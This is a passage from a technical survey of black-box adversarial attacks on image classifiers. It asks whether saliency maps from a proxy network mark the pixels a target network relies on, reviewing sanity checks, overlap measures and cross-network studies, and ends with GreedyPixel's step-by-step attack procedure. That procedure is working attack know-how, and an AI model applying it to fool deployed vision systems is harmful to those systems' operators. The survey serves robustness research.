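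The claim may well be true, but it supports the idea behind the attack only if the reason is that different networks mark nearly the same pixels, which would make any of them a good stand-in for the target. The non-zero rule might instead keep so much of the picture that even quite different maps produce similar masks. Or the location of the mask might hardly matter, in which case a network that marked the wrong places would do equally well. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how large the masks were, how much they overlapped, and how often each version succeeded.

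### Whether the perturbations were smaller

Wang and colleagues write in the abstract of LMOA's journal version that the attack produces images of better visual quality than existing black-box attacks. The LMOA paper's table of l2 sizes doesn't support a claim of smaller perturbations. Taken at face value, LMOA's perturbation (3.96) is nearly six times as large as FGSM's (0.70) and 110 times as large as Boundary Attack's (0.036). FGSM is a white-box method that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. Boundary Attack uses only the target's labels, and gradually moves an image that the target already gets wrong towards the original.

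But the three figures may not be comparable, because the table gives no scale for them and the paper doesn't say whether its authors ran the other attacks themselves. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If LMOA's 3.96 were on that scale, the attack could have changed at most 15 values, by one level each, which is hard to believe for a search that works on thousands of values at once. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same figure means a typical change of 2.6 levels across a 224 × 224 picture, which is plausible.

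On that scale the other two figures look too small. FGSM changes nearly every value by the same amount, and changing every value by just one level gives an l2 size of 1.52, more than twice the figure in the table. Boundary Attack's 0.036 would allow a change of one level in only 84 of the 150,528 values. If the attacks worked with fractions of a level, both figures are possible and LMOA's perturbations are much larger than its competitors', although saving the pictures as ordinary files would have rounded away most of the competitors' changes. Otherwise the figures come from a different scale, and the table can't be used to rank the perturbations by size.

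Theory also suggests that a mask won't give the smallest perturbation. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the picture, and the mask holds a share s of the target's squared gradient. The smallest perturbation that achieves a given change in the loss is then 1/√s times as large as it would be without the mask. It is 15% larger when s is three quarters, 41% larger when s is half, and twice as large when s is a quarter. A mask may still lead to smaller perturbations in practice, because a search with limited queries never gets close to the minimum, and it may get closer in a smaller space.

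The mask might still improve visual quality. People notice a change in a clear sky more easily than the same change in a dog's fur, but the l2 distance is the same for both. A mask that keeps the perturbation on a textured object might therefore hide a larger change, though the l2 figures can't show whether it does.

### The journal versions and what followed

Wang, Yin and colleagues published *PISA*, the journal version of PICA, in *Computers and Security* in 2022. The method is recognisably the same, but they now call the choice of one pixel in two "pixel skipping" and say that any multiobjective evolutionary algorithm can replace NSGA-II as the optimiser. LMOA's journal version came out the same year in the *International Journal of Intelligent Systems*. Neither journal abstract mentions a new ablation of the map, a random mask or a second proxy.

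Later work along similar lines reported how many pixels the attacks changed, which the 2021 papers did not. *Sensitive region aware black box adversarial attacks* (2023) also combines a transferable map with an evolutionary search, but its map marks sensitive regions and the search adjusts which of them to use during the attack. The attack succeeded on 96.43% of ImageNet images while changing less than 20% of the pixels. With a limit that tight, a map that marks the wrong regions could well make the attack fail, so this success rate is a more demanding test than LMOA's 100%. It still doesn't isolate the map's contribution from the rest of the attack.

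Williams (2023), in *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation*, focused on the search. The attack draws new candidates from two probability distributions that imitate the mixing and random alteration of an evolutionary algorithm. Williams reports that, with a low query budget on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the attack succeeded more often and changed fewer pixels than Sparse-RS, an established black-box attack, and leading white-box attacks of the same type. Better search methods can evidently bring large gains, so when an attack combines a map with a new optimiser, it is even riskier to credit the map for the attack's success.

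As future work, PICA's conclusion proposes designing an evolutionary algorithm specifically for black-box attacks and reducing the number of pixels without using a proxy model.

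## How can one measure whether a proxy map is faithful to the target?

A map is faithful to a network if it marks the parts of the picture that the network relies on. For a proxy map, this involves three questions, each with its own test:

1. Is the map true to the proxy? Scramble the proxy's weights and see whether the map changes.
2. Does the map agree with the target's own map? Compute the same kind of map on both networks and compare them.
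3. Does the target react when the marked pixels change? Change them and record the target's output.

The scrambling test requires access only to the proxy. Comparing the proxy's map with the target's requires access to the target's internals, so researchers have to use an open network as the target. The pixel-changing test requires only queries to the target, as long as the target returns scores.

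A map can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a mapping method just outlines the edges in a picture, any two networks' maps will agree perfectly, but neither will reflect its network. A map can also accurately reflect the proxy while the target relies on something else, as in the earlier example of the dog on a lawn.

Two maps can disagree even when both mark pixels that matter to the target. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided pictures into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's confidence with the rest blurred. For VGG-19, they found about seven such sets per picture, each with about seven patches. If the proxy's map marks one of the target's sets and the target's own map marks another, the maps barely overlap, even though either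 set is enough for the target to recognise the object.

### Scrambling the proxy

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back block by block from the output, and recomputed the map after each step. They also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

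Scrambling the network's blocks changed the input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps. But guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many blocks were scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

This seems to favour the maps that proxy attacks use, but later work makes the result less clear. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that noise helps a map pass. Input-gradient maps are noisy, and a noisy map seems to change a lot whatever happens to the network, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reduced the noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies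 of the picture. The gradient maps then changed much less under scrambling, although the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still measures the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, which would give pure noise a nearly perfect score.

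A faithful map can also fail a test that scrambles the network's later layers and expects the map to change. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers can't either. Binder and colleagues point out that a faithful map should then leave the lake blank whether or not the later layers are scrambled. Scrambling every layer, or starting from the input, avoids part of this problem. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients at marking regions that lowered the network's confidence when blurred.

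The result of a sanity check also depends on the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that when a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may produce a map that highlights it. They paired pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair as espresso. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but both pictures on an untrained one, so it passed the check.

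*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested saliency methods on chest X-rays. To pass, a method's maps from the trained and scrambled networks had to be less alike than maps of two different X-rays. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, while plain gradients failed on one. On that dataset, the results for guided backpropagation and plain gradients were the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues found.

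A tester therefore shouldn't rely on a published result showing that a mapping method passed a randomisation test. It is safer to scramble the weights of the actual proxy and recompute the maps for the pictures under test, with Arun and colleagues' threshold as a reference point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends at least one randomisation test and a separate measure of faithfulness. The separate measure is needed because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

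### Comparing two maps

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two masks A and B:

IoU = (pixels in both A and B) / (pixels in A or B or both)

The overlap score between two masks is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no pixels. It ignores the map's values within each mask, and it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a distant one.

Spearman rank correlation compares two priority orders. If d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks and n is the number of pixels, then without ties it equals

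1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation between two maps is 1 if they rank the pixels in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With four pixels, swapping the top two gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two. The measure doesn't use the sizes of the map's values, and it gives equal weight to all parts of the ranking, including the thousands of pixels that an attack would never reach.

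Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in both maps and averages the results. For one patch, the formula is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean of a map's values in the patch, σ² is their variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. SSIM takes local patterns into account but ignores how important each patch is. Where both maps are blank, the formula gives exactly 1. Two maps that mark different 5% areas on a blank background therefore score close to 0.9, even though their IoU is zero.

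The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as sensitive to scrambling, but when similarity was measured by SSIM, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those from guided backpropagation.

The proxy's and target's maps should also come from the same mapping method. *Challenging the Black Box* (Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues, 2024) computed different kinds of map on a single network trained to identify wood and found an average correlation of only 0.17 between them. If a tester compares Grad-CAM on the proxy with input gradients on the target, the difference in method alone may produce a low score.

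### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose two masks each cover a share p of the picture, with pixels chosen independently. They have a share p² in common and together cover 2p − p², so the expected IoU is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share covered by each mask | Expected IoU |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.04/0.36 = 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.16/0.64 = 0.25 |
| 94% | 0.89 |

The last row uses the share that the non-zero rule kept after interpolation in the earlier 3 × 3 example. With masks that large, an IoU of 0.89 would be no evidence of agreement.

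A difference in mask size also lowers IoU. A 20% mask that lies entirely inside a 40% mask has an IoU of only 0.5 with it. Keeping the top k pixels of each map makes the masks the same size. Williamson and colleagues did this to compare maps for two classes, and measured the share of one mask's pixels that are also in the other. If the masks were random, the expected share would be p, the fraction of the image each mask covers, so their threshold of one half for 5% masks is ten times the chance level.

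Real masks overlap more than masks of randomly chosen pixels would, because photographers tend to put the subject near the middle. Suppose both masks cover 20% of the picture but always fall within a central area that makes up half of it. Each then covers 40% of that area, so the expected IoU rises from 0.11 to 0.25, even if the masks are otherwise independent.

Smooth maps raise the IoU expected by chance further because they mark connected blobs instead of scattered pixels. In an extreme case, the picture is divided into five equal tiles and each mask covers one at random. The two masks coincide a fifth of the time, for an IoU of 1, and otherwise don't overlap, for an IoU of 0. The average is 0.2, nearly twice the 0.11 for scattered pixels. The average also hides large differences between pictures, so a few striking examples are weak evidence that a proxy map is faithful.

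*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) warns that a method could produce convincing maps of faces by marking the centre, without using the recognition network. Any comparison therefore needs a centred control, such as a blob that is brightest in the middle, fades towards the edges, and is the same for every picture.

Arun and colleagues' X-ray study shows how well a fixed map can score. They averaged the marked disease areas from their training and validation images and used the result as the map for every new X-ray. For locating pneumonia, this map scored 0.465, better than seven of the eight mapping methods, the best of which scored 0.519. The score measures overlap with areas marked as diseased, not with another network's map, but a fixed map could do equally well in that comparison if both networks rely on the areas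 where disease usually appears.

### Removing and revealing pixels

The tester changes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records the target's confidence in the original label. For a deletion curve, the tester starts with the whole picture and replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, using black or a blurred version of the picture. If the map is faithful, the confidence drops early and the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with a blurred or blank picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

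These curves usually test a map on the network that produced it. Jiang and colleagues instead compute the map on one network and record the confidence of another, which they call cross-testing. Testing a proxy map requires computing the map on the proxy and recording the target's confidence, because swapping the two networks' roles can change the result.

Networks also differ in how confident they usually are. Jiang and colleagues adjust for this by converting the area s into

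(s − b) / (t − b)

where t is the second network's average confidence on whole pictures and b is its average on fully blurred ones. A score of 0 means that its average confidence along the curve was no higher than on blurred pictures, and a score of 1 means that it was as high as on whole pictures.

Suppose a target's confidence is 0.05 on the blurred picture and then 0.45, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 as the tester reveals each further quarter in the proxy map's order. Each step is a quarter of the width, so the area is

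s = ¼ × (0.05/2 + 0.45 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85/2) = 0.60

If b is 0.05 and t is 0.85, the normalised score is 0.55/0.80 = 0.69. This curve takes five queries, and a curve with 5% steps takes 21. A black-box tester can easily make that many queries if the target returns scores.

### Why masking tests can mislead

Removing pixels produces images unlike any in the network's training data, so its confidence may drop because the image is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect on a transformer that classifies breast scans. They computed deletion curves, for which lower scores are better, for Grad-CAM and a random map, using several ways of removing patches.

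| How they removed patches | Random map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with a value darker than any in the scans | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| Fill with the scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Leave the patch out of the network's calculations | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With the extreme fill, Grad-CAM appears almost worthless, while the other two methods clearly beat the random map. The network was right on only 57% of its test scans, and the study covers a single task, so the exact figures may not apply to photographs. Leaving a patch out of the calculations also requires access to the network. A black-box tester has to fill the patch instead, and should check that the result doesn't depend on the fill. Nieradzik and colleagues give an example where starting from a black picture instead of a blurred one changes the insertion curves.

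Deletion can also miss pixels that matter. If the target can recognise the object from any of several sets of patches, removing one set may hardly lower its confidence, even though that set alone would be enough. Running both deletion and insertion helps identify such cases.

Masking is also a poor test for attacks limited to small changes, because it measures how the target reacts to losing a pixel rather than to a slight change in it. In the earlier two-pixel example, a deletion test would favour the evidence map, although the attacker would need the sensitivity map.

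A better test for small changes uses the share s of the target's squared gradient that lies inside the mask. A black-box tester can't calculate this share but can estimate it from scores. The tester raises or lowers each value in the mask by the same tiny amount ε, choosing the directions at random, and records the change in the loss. If the loss is roughly linear, the average squared change over many such patterns approaches

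ε² × (sum of the squared gradients inside the mask)

Dividing this average by the one for the whole picture gives s. With 100 random patterns for each, the estimate of s is typically off by about 20%, as long as the target doesn't round its scores too coarsely. The mask suits a gradient-estimating search if s is clearly larger than the mask's share of the picture.

### What a sound test would include

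A score for the proxy's map is hard to interpret without a ceiling and a floor for comparison. The natural ceiling is the score of the target's own map, computed with the same method for the same label. It is an exact upper limit only in the small-change test, where ranking pixels by the target's squared gradient gives the highest possible s for any mask size. In a masking test, another map can occasionally score higher.

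The proxy's map should score better than two baselines, a random map and the centred map. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) argues that a good measure should give random maps a clearly distinct score, since they contain no information about the network. If a random map scores as well as the target's own map, the measure can't be used to judge the proxy's.

All four maps should mark the same number of pixels in the same pictures, and the masking test should use the same fill for each. Comparing the maps picture by picture then removes the effect of some pictures being easier than others. The success of a full attack could also measure faithfulness, but it depends on the search as well as the map.

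Here are invented insertion results for the target in the worked example:

| Map that sets the order | Confidence at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% revealed | Area | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own | 0.05, 0.65, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Proxy's | 0.05, 0.45, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Centred blob | 0.05, 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

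The proxy's map closes three quarters of the gap between a random map and the target's own map, but only half of the gap between a centred map and the target's. Starting in the middle of the picture, without a proxy, would have given two thirds of the proxy map's advantage over the random map.

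## How well do the maps of different networks agree?

A proxy map helps only if the proxy and the target rely on roughly the same regions. Most of the evidence comes from studies of whether maps can be trusted as explanations, so the experiments don't always match an attacker's situation.

### Six networks rating the same pictures

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared six networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They kept each network's pretrained weights fixed and trained only a small add-on that turns the network's features into a rating. For each network, they trained ten add-ons from different random starting points and on different splits of the pictures. They compared the Grad-CAM maps for 138 test pictures.

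The table shows how closely the ten versions of each network agreed. Barlow Twins is a ResNet that learned its features without labels.

| Network | Correlation between maps | IoU, top 5% of pixels | IoU, top 25% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| VGG-19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
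| DenseNet-161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The average correlations between different networks were low to moderate. The two VGG networks produced maps unlike those of the other four. Correlations were also strong on some pictures and weak on others, so the same proxy could guide an attack well on one picture and badly on another.

The contrast between 0.99 and "moderate" exaggerates the effect of architecture. Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of feature maps, and all ten versions of a network used the same feature maps, so only the weights could differ. A proxy and a target rarely share feature maps, though they might if the target's owner had added a new final stage to a public network and the tester happened to use that network as the proxy.

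The task may also have lowered the agreement between networks. Authenticity is a vague quality, and the networks' predictions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.50 to 0.63. The VGG networks seem to have learned to judge picture quality instead. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the ratings that quality could explain, the VGG predictions barely correlated with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other networks' correlations were 0.15 to 0.24. Networks that classify the main object in a photograph have a more definite target, so their maps may agree better.

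Agreement was lower still with two methods that hide parts of the picture. One covers a square around each pixel, using squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide, and averages the drop in the rating. The average correlation between its maps for different networks was near zero, except between the two VGGs, where it was 0.35. On a few pictures the correlation was above 0.5. The other method, LIME, hides random combinations of small regions and fits a linear model to the results. These models fit only moderately well, but LIME's maps for different versions of one network had correlations of 0.76 to 0.88, so noise in the method can't be the main reason the networks disagreed.

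### Chest X-rays

In their X-ray study, Arun and colleagues retrained whole networks, which makes for a fairer comparison. They compared the maps of two separately trained copies of Inception-v3, and then those of Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. All the networks detected pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) reasonably well.

XRAI, which divides the picture into regions and adds them to the map in order of importance, was the most reproducible of the eight mapping methods. SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the picture, was among the least reproducible. The table gives SSIM scores for both. Its last column, from the same study's scrambling test, compares maps of different X-rays.

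| Condition and method | Same X-ray, two copies of Inception-v3 | Same X-ray, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 | Different X-rays, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| Pneumonia, XRAI | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| Pneumonia, SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 |

For pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of two unrelated X-rays on one network were more alike than its maps of the same X-ray on two networks. Plain input gradients showed the same pattern, with an SSIM of 0.239 for unrelated X-rays and 0.169 for the two networks. This doesn't prove that the networks relied on unrelated regions, because their maps can differ in smoothness or scale, which lowers SSIM even if the maps peak in the same places. A fairer baseline would compare different X-rays on different networks. For pneumonia, XRAI's maps of the same X-ray on two networks were more alike than its maps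 of unrelated X-rays, so the X-ray clearly had some influence.

XRAI's high scores are also weaker evidence than they look. When Arun and colleagues scrambled all of Inception-v3's weights, the XRAI maps for pneumothorax still had an SSIM of 0.814 with the originals, higher than the 0.643 between the maps of two trained copies. Much of XRAI's agreement probably comes from how it divides the picture into regions, which doesn't depend on the network.

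Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test, so its agreement is more informative. Its SSIM between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 was above 0.5 for pneumonia but below 0.5 for pneumothorax. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on pneumonia alone, compared five methods using rank correlation instead of SSIM. Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures, ahead of XRAI's, and those of the two SmoothGrad variants were the least similar. Grad-CAM is therefore among the more reproducible methods, but its exact rank depends on the measure. Some of the agreement on pneumonia may also reflect where the disease usually appears, since a fixed map located it well.

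### Testing one network on another's map

Two different maps can both mark regions that the target recognises. Cross-testing accounts for this by measuring one network's confidence on the regions marked on another network's map. Jiang and colleagues ran this test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 13 existing networks and six modified versions of two of them. Their mapping method, iGOS++, searches for a small set of regions that keeps the network's confidence high when revealed and lowers it when removed.

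The table shows normalised insertion scores for six of the networks, where 0 corresponds to a blurred picture and 1 to the whole picture. Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that uses some design choices from transformers. The distilled version of DeiT-S was trained partly to match the outputs of a convolutional network.

| Source of the map | Tested on VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S | DeiT-S, distilled |
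|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DeiT-S | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

When Jiang and colleagues plotted the networks by the similarity of their scores, older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXt variants and ordinary transformers formed separate groups. Distilled transformers lay closer to the convolutional networks. The table shows the same shift. Distillation raised the score of DeiT-S's map from 0.70 to 0.79 on VGG-19 and from 0.76 to 0.84 on ResNet-50.

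The scores also depend on which network supplies the map. VGG-19's map scored 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T's map scored only 0.65 on VGG-19. Jiang and colleagues suggest that older convolutional networks use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. An older network's map would then mark regions that nearly every network uses, while a newer network's map may leave out the few features that VGG-19 relies on. When they filled the hidden areas with zeros instead of a blurred picture, the gap was wider, with scores of 0.71 and 0.32.

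The comparison didn't include a random or centred map, so a score of 0.82 could be far better or only slightly better than a centred map's.

The scores on the diagonal also have an advantage, because iGOS++ optimises each map on the network it explains. Retrained copies of the same network give a fairer comparison. When Jiang and colleagues tested copies of Swin-T on one another's maps, the average score was 0.87, compared with 0.94 for the original network on its own map and 0.82 for Swin-T on VGG-19's map. The average drop between copies was therefore more than half the drop from using VGG-19's map, though the copies' scores varied a lot.

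They repeated the test on eight of the networks with Score-CAM, which is closer to the maps in LMOA and PICA. Like CAM, it adds up weighted feature maps, but it sets the weights by running masked versions of the picture through the network. On all seven other networks, VGG-19's map had a higher insertion score than the network's own map. On ConvNeXt-T, for instance, VGG-19's map scored 0.75 and ConvNeXt-T's own map scored 0.63. On DeiT-S, the scores were 0.76 and 0.66.

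The target's own map would therefore have been a worse guide than VGG-19's, at least for revealing the object. Score-CAM seems to work better on VGG-19 than on newer networks, and this advantage was larger than the loss from using a different network from the target. Low agreement between the two maps doesn't always mean the proxy is a poor choice, since the target's map may be the worse one.

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, ran a simpler version of the test. They multiplied each picture by one network's map to fade out unimportant areas, then measured how accurately other networks classified what was left. The table gives results for two mapping methods. Soundness saliency looks for regions that are enough for the network to recognise the class even when another picture fills the rest.

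| Source of the map and method | Accuracy of the source network | Accuracy of EfficientNet-B6 | Accuracy of EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, no map | 78.4% (B7), 89.9% (ViT) | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, soundness saliency | 74.1% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| ViT, soundness saliency | 88.8% | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7, Grad-CAM | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| ViT, Grad-CAM | 58.6% | 44.2% | 43.5% |

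With soundness saliency, the other networks lost at most 4.2 percentage points, even when the map came from a transformer. With Grad-CAM, they lost 20 to 34 points, but the source networks lost 20 to 31 points on their own maps. Most of the loss therefore came from what Grad-CAM left out, and little from switching networks.

Kadir and colleagues conclude that networks trained on the same data learn shared features. Their results are consistent with that, but a map that keeps most of the picture would also preserve accuracy. They report neither the size of the regions kept nor the accuracy with random regions of the same size. The three EfficientNets are also versions of one design, so the test with ViT is more informative.

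Neither cross-testing study includes SqueezeNet, the proxy for LMOA and PICA. Those attacks targeted ResNet-101 and Inception-v3, so the proxy and target were both conventional convolutional networks, the pairing for which borrowed maps did best in the table. The newest architecture in any of these comparisons is ConvNeXt, from 2022, and the results may not hold for classifiers built since then.

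### What a borrowed mask can miss

The benefit of a partly correct mask depends on how the target network combines evidence. Jiang and colleagues describe two patterns. A compositional network builds its confidence from many parts of the image, so hiding one part lowers that confidence only slightly. A disjunctive network can reach high confidence from any one of several small sets of parts.

Suppose four patches of a picture matter, A to D, and the target's confidence is 0.9. If the target is compositional, each patch might add 0.2 to a base of 0.1. Masking any two patches lowers the confidence to 0.5, which is half the drop from masking all four. If the target is disjunctive, its confidence might stay high as long as either A and B or C and D are both intact. Masking A and B then has no effect, but a mask of the same size over A and C breaks both pairs.

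To estimate how compositional each network is, Jiang and colleagues took the smallest sets of patches that nearly preserved its confidence and removed further patches. They counted the reduced sets that still kept at least half of the confidence on the full picture:

| Network | Reduced sets per picture |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 297 |
| VGG-19 | 330 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 468 |
| DeiT-S | 2,408 |
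| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 |

Older convolutional networks and the distilled transformer are therefore more disjunctive, while ConvNeXt-T and ordinary transformers are more compositional. The main cause seems to be how the network rescales its internal values. Batch normalisation, which is standard in older convolutional networks, rescales each feature separately. When Jiang and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, the counts fell by almost 80%.

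A narrow mask is riskier than a wide one against a disjunctive target, because it is more likely to leave a complete set of evidence untouched. This may be one reason why LMOA succeeded on every photograph, since both of its targets use batch normalisation and its rule for building masks could keep much of the picture. The risk from a narrow mask is smaller than the four-patch example suggests, because real sets often share patches, so changing one patch can break several sets. A perturbation can also add evidence for another class without breaking any set.

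### An attack based on shared attention

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, argue that different networks have similar attention maps and that this makes attention a good target. As evidence of similarity, they show the maps of VGG-19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 for three photographs, but they give no similarity score. They measure whether attacks on attention transfer to other networks.

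Their attack, AoA, is a pure transfer attack. Such attacks usually just raise the proxy's classification loss, but AoA also weakens the attention map for the true class relative to the map for the second most likely class. Chen and colleagues used ResNet-50 to perturb about 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then tested the results on seven other networks. They compared several versions of AoA with PGD, a standard method that uses only the classification loss. The table shows averages over the seven networks.

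| What the attack tries to change on ResNet-50 | Average error rate on the other networks |
|---|---|
| Classification loss only (PGD) | 44.1% |
| Location of attention for the true class | 48.2% |
| Total attention for the true class | 48.3% |
| Difference between the totals for the top two classes | 37.8% |
| Ratio between the totals for the top two classes | 54.1% |
| The same ratio and the classification loss (AoA) | 57.4% |

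AoA beat PGD on every target, by 11 to 17 percentage points. This is good evidence that an attention-based loss can improve transfer, but much weaker evidence that networks attend to the same places. AoA sums each attention map over the whole picture, so the loss doesn't depend on where the attention falls. Only the version in the second row of the table is designed to move attention elsewhere, and it beat PGD by 4 points on average.

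The form of the loss had a larger effect. Switching from the difference between two totals to the ratio of the same totals raised the average error rate from 37.8% to 54.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest the ratio transfers better because the sizes of attention values vary between networks.

None of these versions tests a borrowed mask, because AoA can change every pixel and takes the direction of each change from the proxy.

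### Why regions can agree when pixels don't

Coarse maps generally agreed better than fine ones. In the study of authenticity ratings, Grad-CAM maps from different networks correlated moderately, while maps from pixel-by-pixel masking had correlations near zero. On the X-rays, XRAI's region maps agreed better than input gradients did.

This is partly what one would expect from the way networks learn. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on either of them and give nearly the same answer. Suppose a picture is a row of eight pixels and the object covers the first four. The proxy and the target each compute a simple weighted sum, with these gradients:

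```
pixel              1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
proxy's gradient   2  0  2  0  0  0  0  0
target's gradient  0  2  0  2  0  0  0  0
```

If pixels 1 and 2 have the same brightness, and so do 3 and 4, the two networks give the picture the same score. Training on photographs like this doesn't push either network to favor one pixel of a pair. But their gradients are orthogonal, so moving the picture along the proxy's gradient doesn't change the target's score. The correlation between the two rows is −0.33.

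Averaging each pair of neighbours gives 1, 1, 0, 0 for both networks, so their coarse maps are identical. A mask made from the coarse map keeps pixels 1 to 4, which contain all of the target's squared gradient, whereas a mask made from the proxy's top two pixels keeps 1 and 3, which contain none of it. Averaging discards information about the proxy, but here that information was useless for attacking the target.

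Real networks won't differ this neatly. The X-ray results also don't show how much of the disagreement between gradients is about which pixels matter, because Arun and colleagues kept the signs of the values when they compared maps. Two networks sensitive to the same pixels in opposite directions would have scored as if they disagreed. A difference in sign would ruin a transferred perturbation but hardly affect GreedyPixel, which tests both directions on the target.

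Coarse maps also aren't always more useful just because they agree better. Blurring any two maps tends to make them more alike, even if they come from unrelated pictures, and a very coarse map leaves almost as many pixels to search as there would be without a map.

GreedyPixel is more exposed to disagreements between neighbouring pixels than LMOA or PICA, because it ranks single pixels by the proxy's gradient and can test only a few thousand of them within its budget. A tester could reduce the risk by averaging gradient magnitudes over small blocks before ranking. In the example, pixels 2 and 4 would then tie with 1 and 3, and the search would test them before moving to pixels outside the object.

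## How much does a proxy map speed up the search?

GreedyPixel measures the speedup most directly. Wang and colleagues ran the same search on the same pictures with the target's own map, with several proxies' maps, and in random order. The proxy maps can therefore be judged against the target's own map as an upper reference point and random order as a lower one. The comparison did not include a centred map.

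### How GreedyPixel uses the map

The attack tries to lower a loss, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Logits are the raw scores a network converts into confidences. A tester who sees only confidences can still calculate this loss, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two confidences. The loss is positive while the target classifies the image correctly and negative once the label changes.

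The attack has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of this loss on the proxy for every colour value in the original picture.
2. Drop the signs and add up each pixel's three values. Rank the pixels by this sum.
3. Go down the ranking. At each pixel, query the target with all eight ways of raising or lowering the three colours by the maximum amount, ε, and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
4. Stop when the loss is negative or the queries run out.

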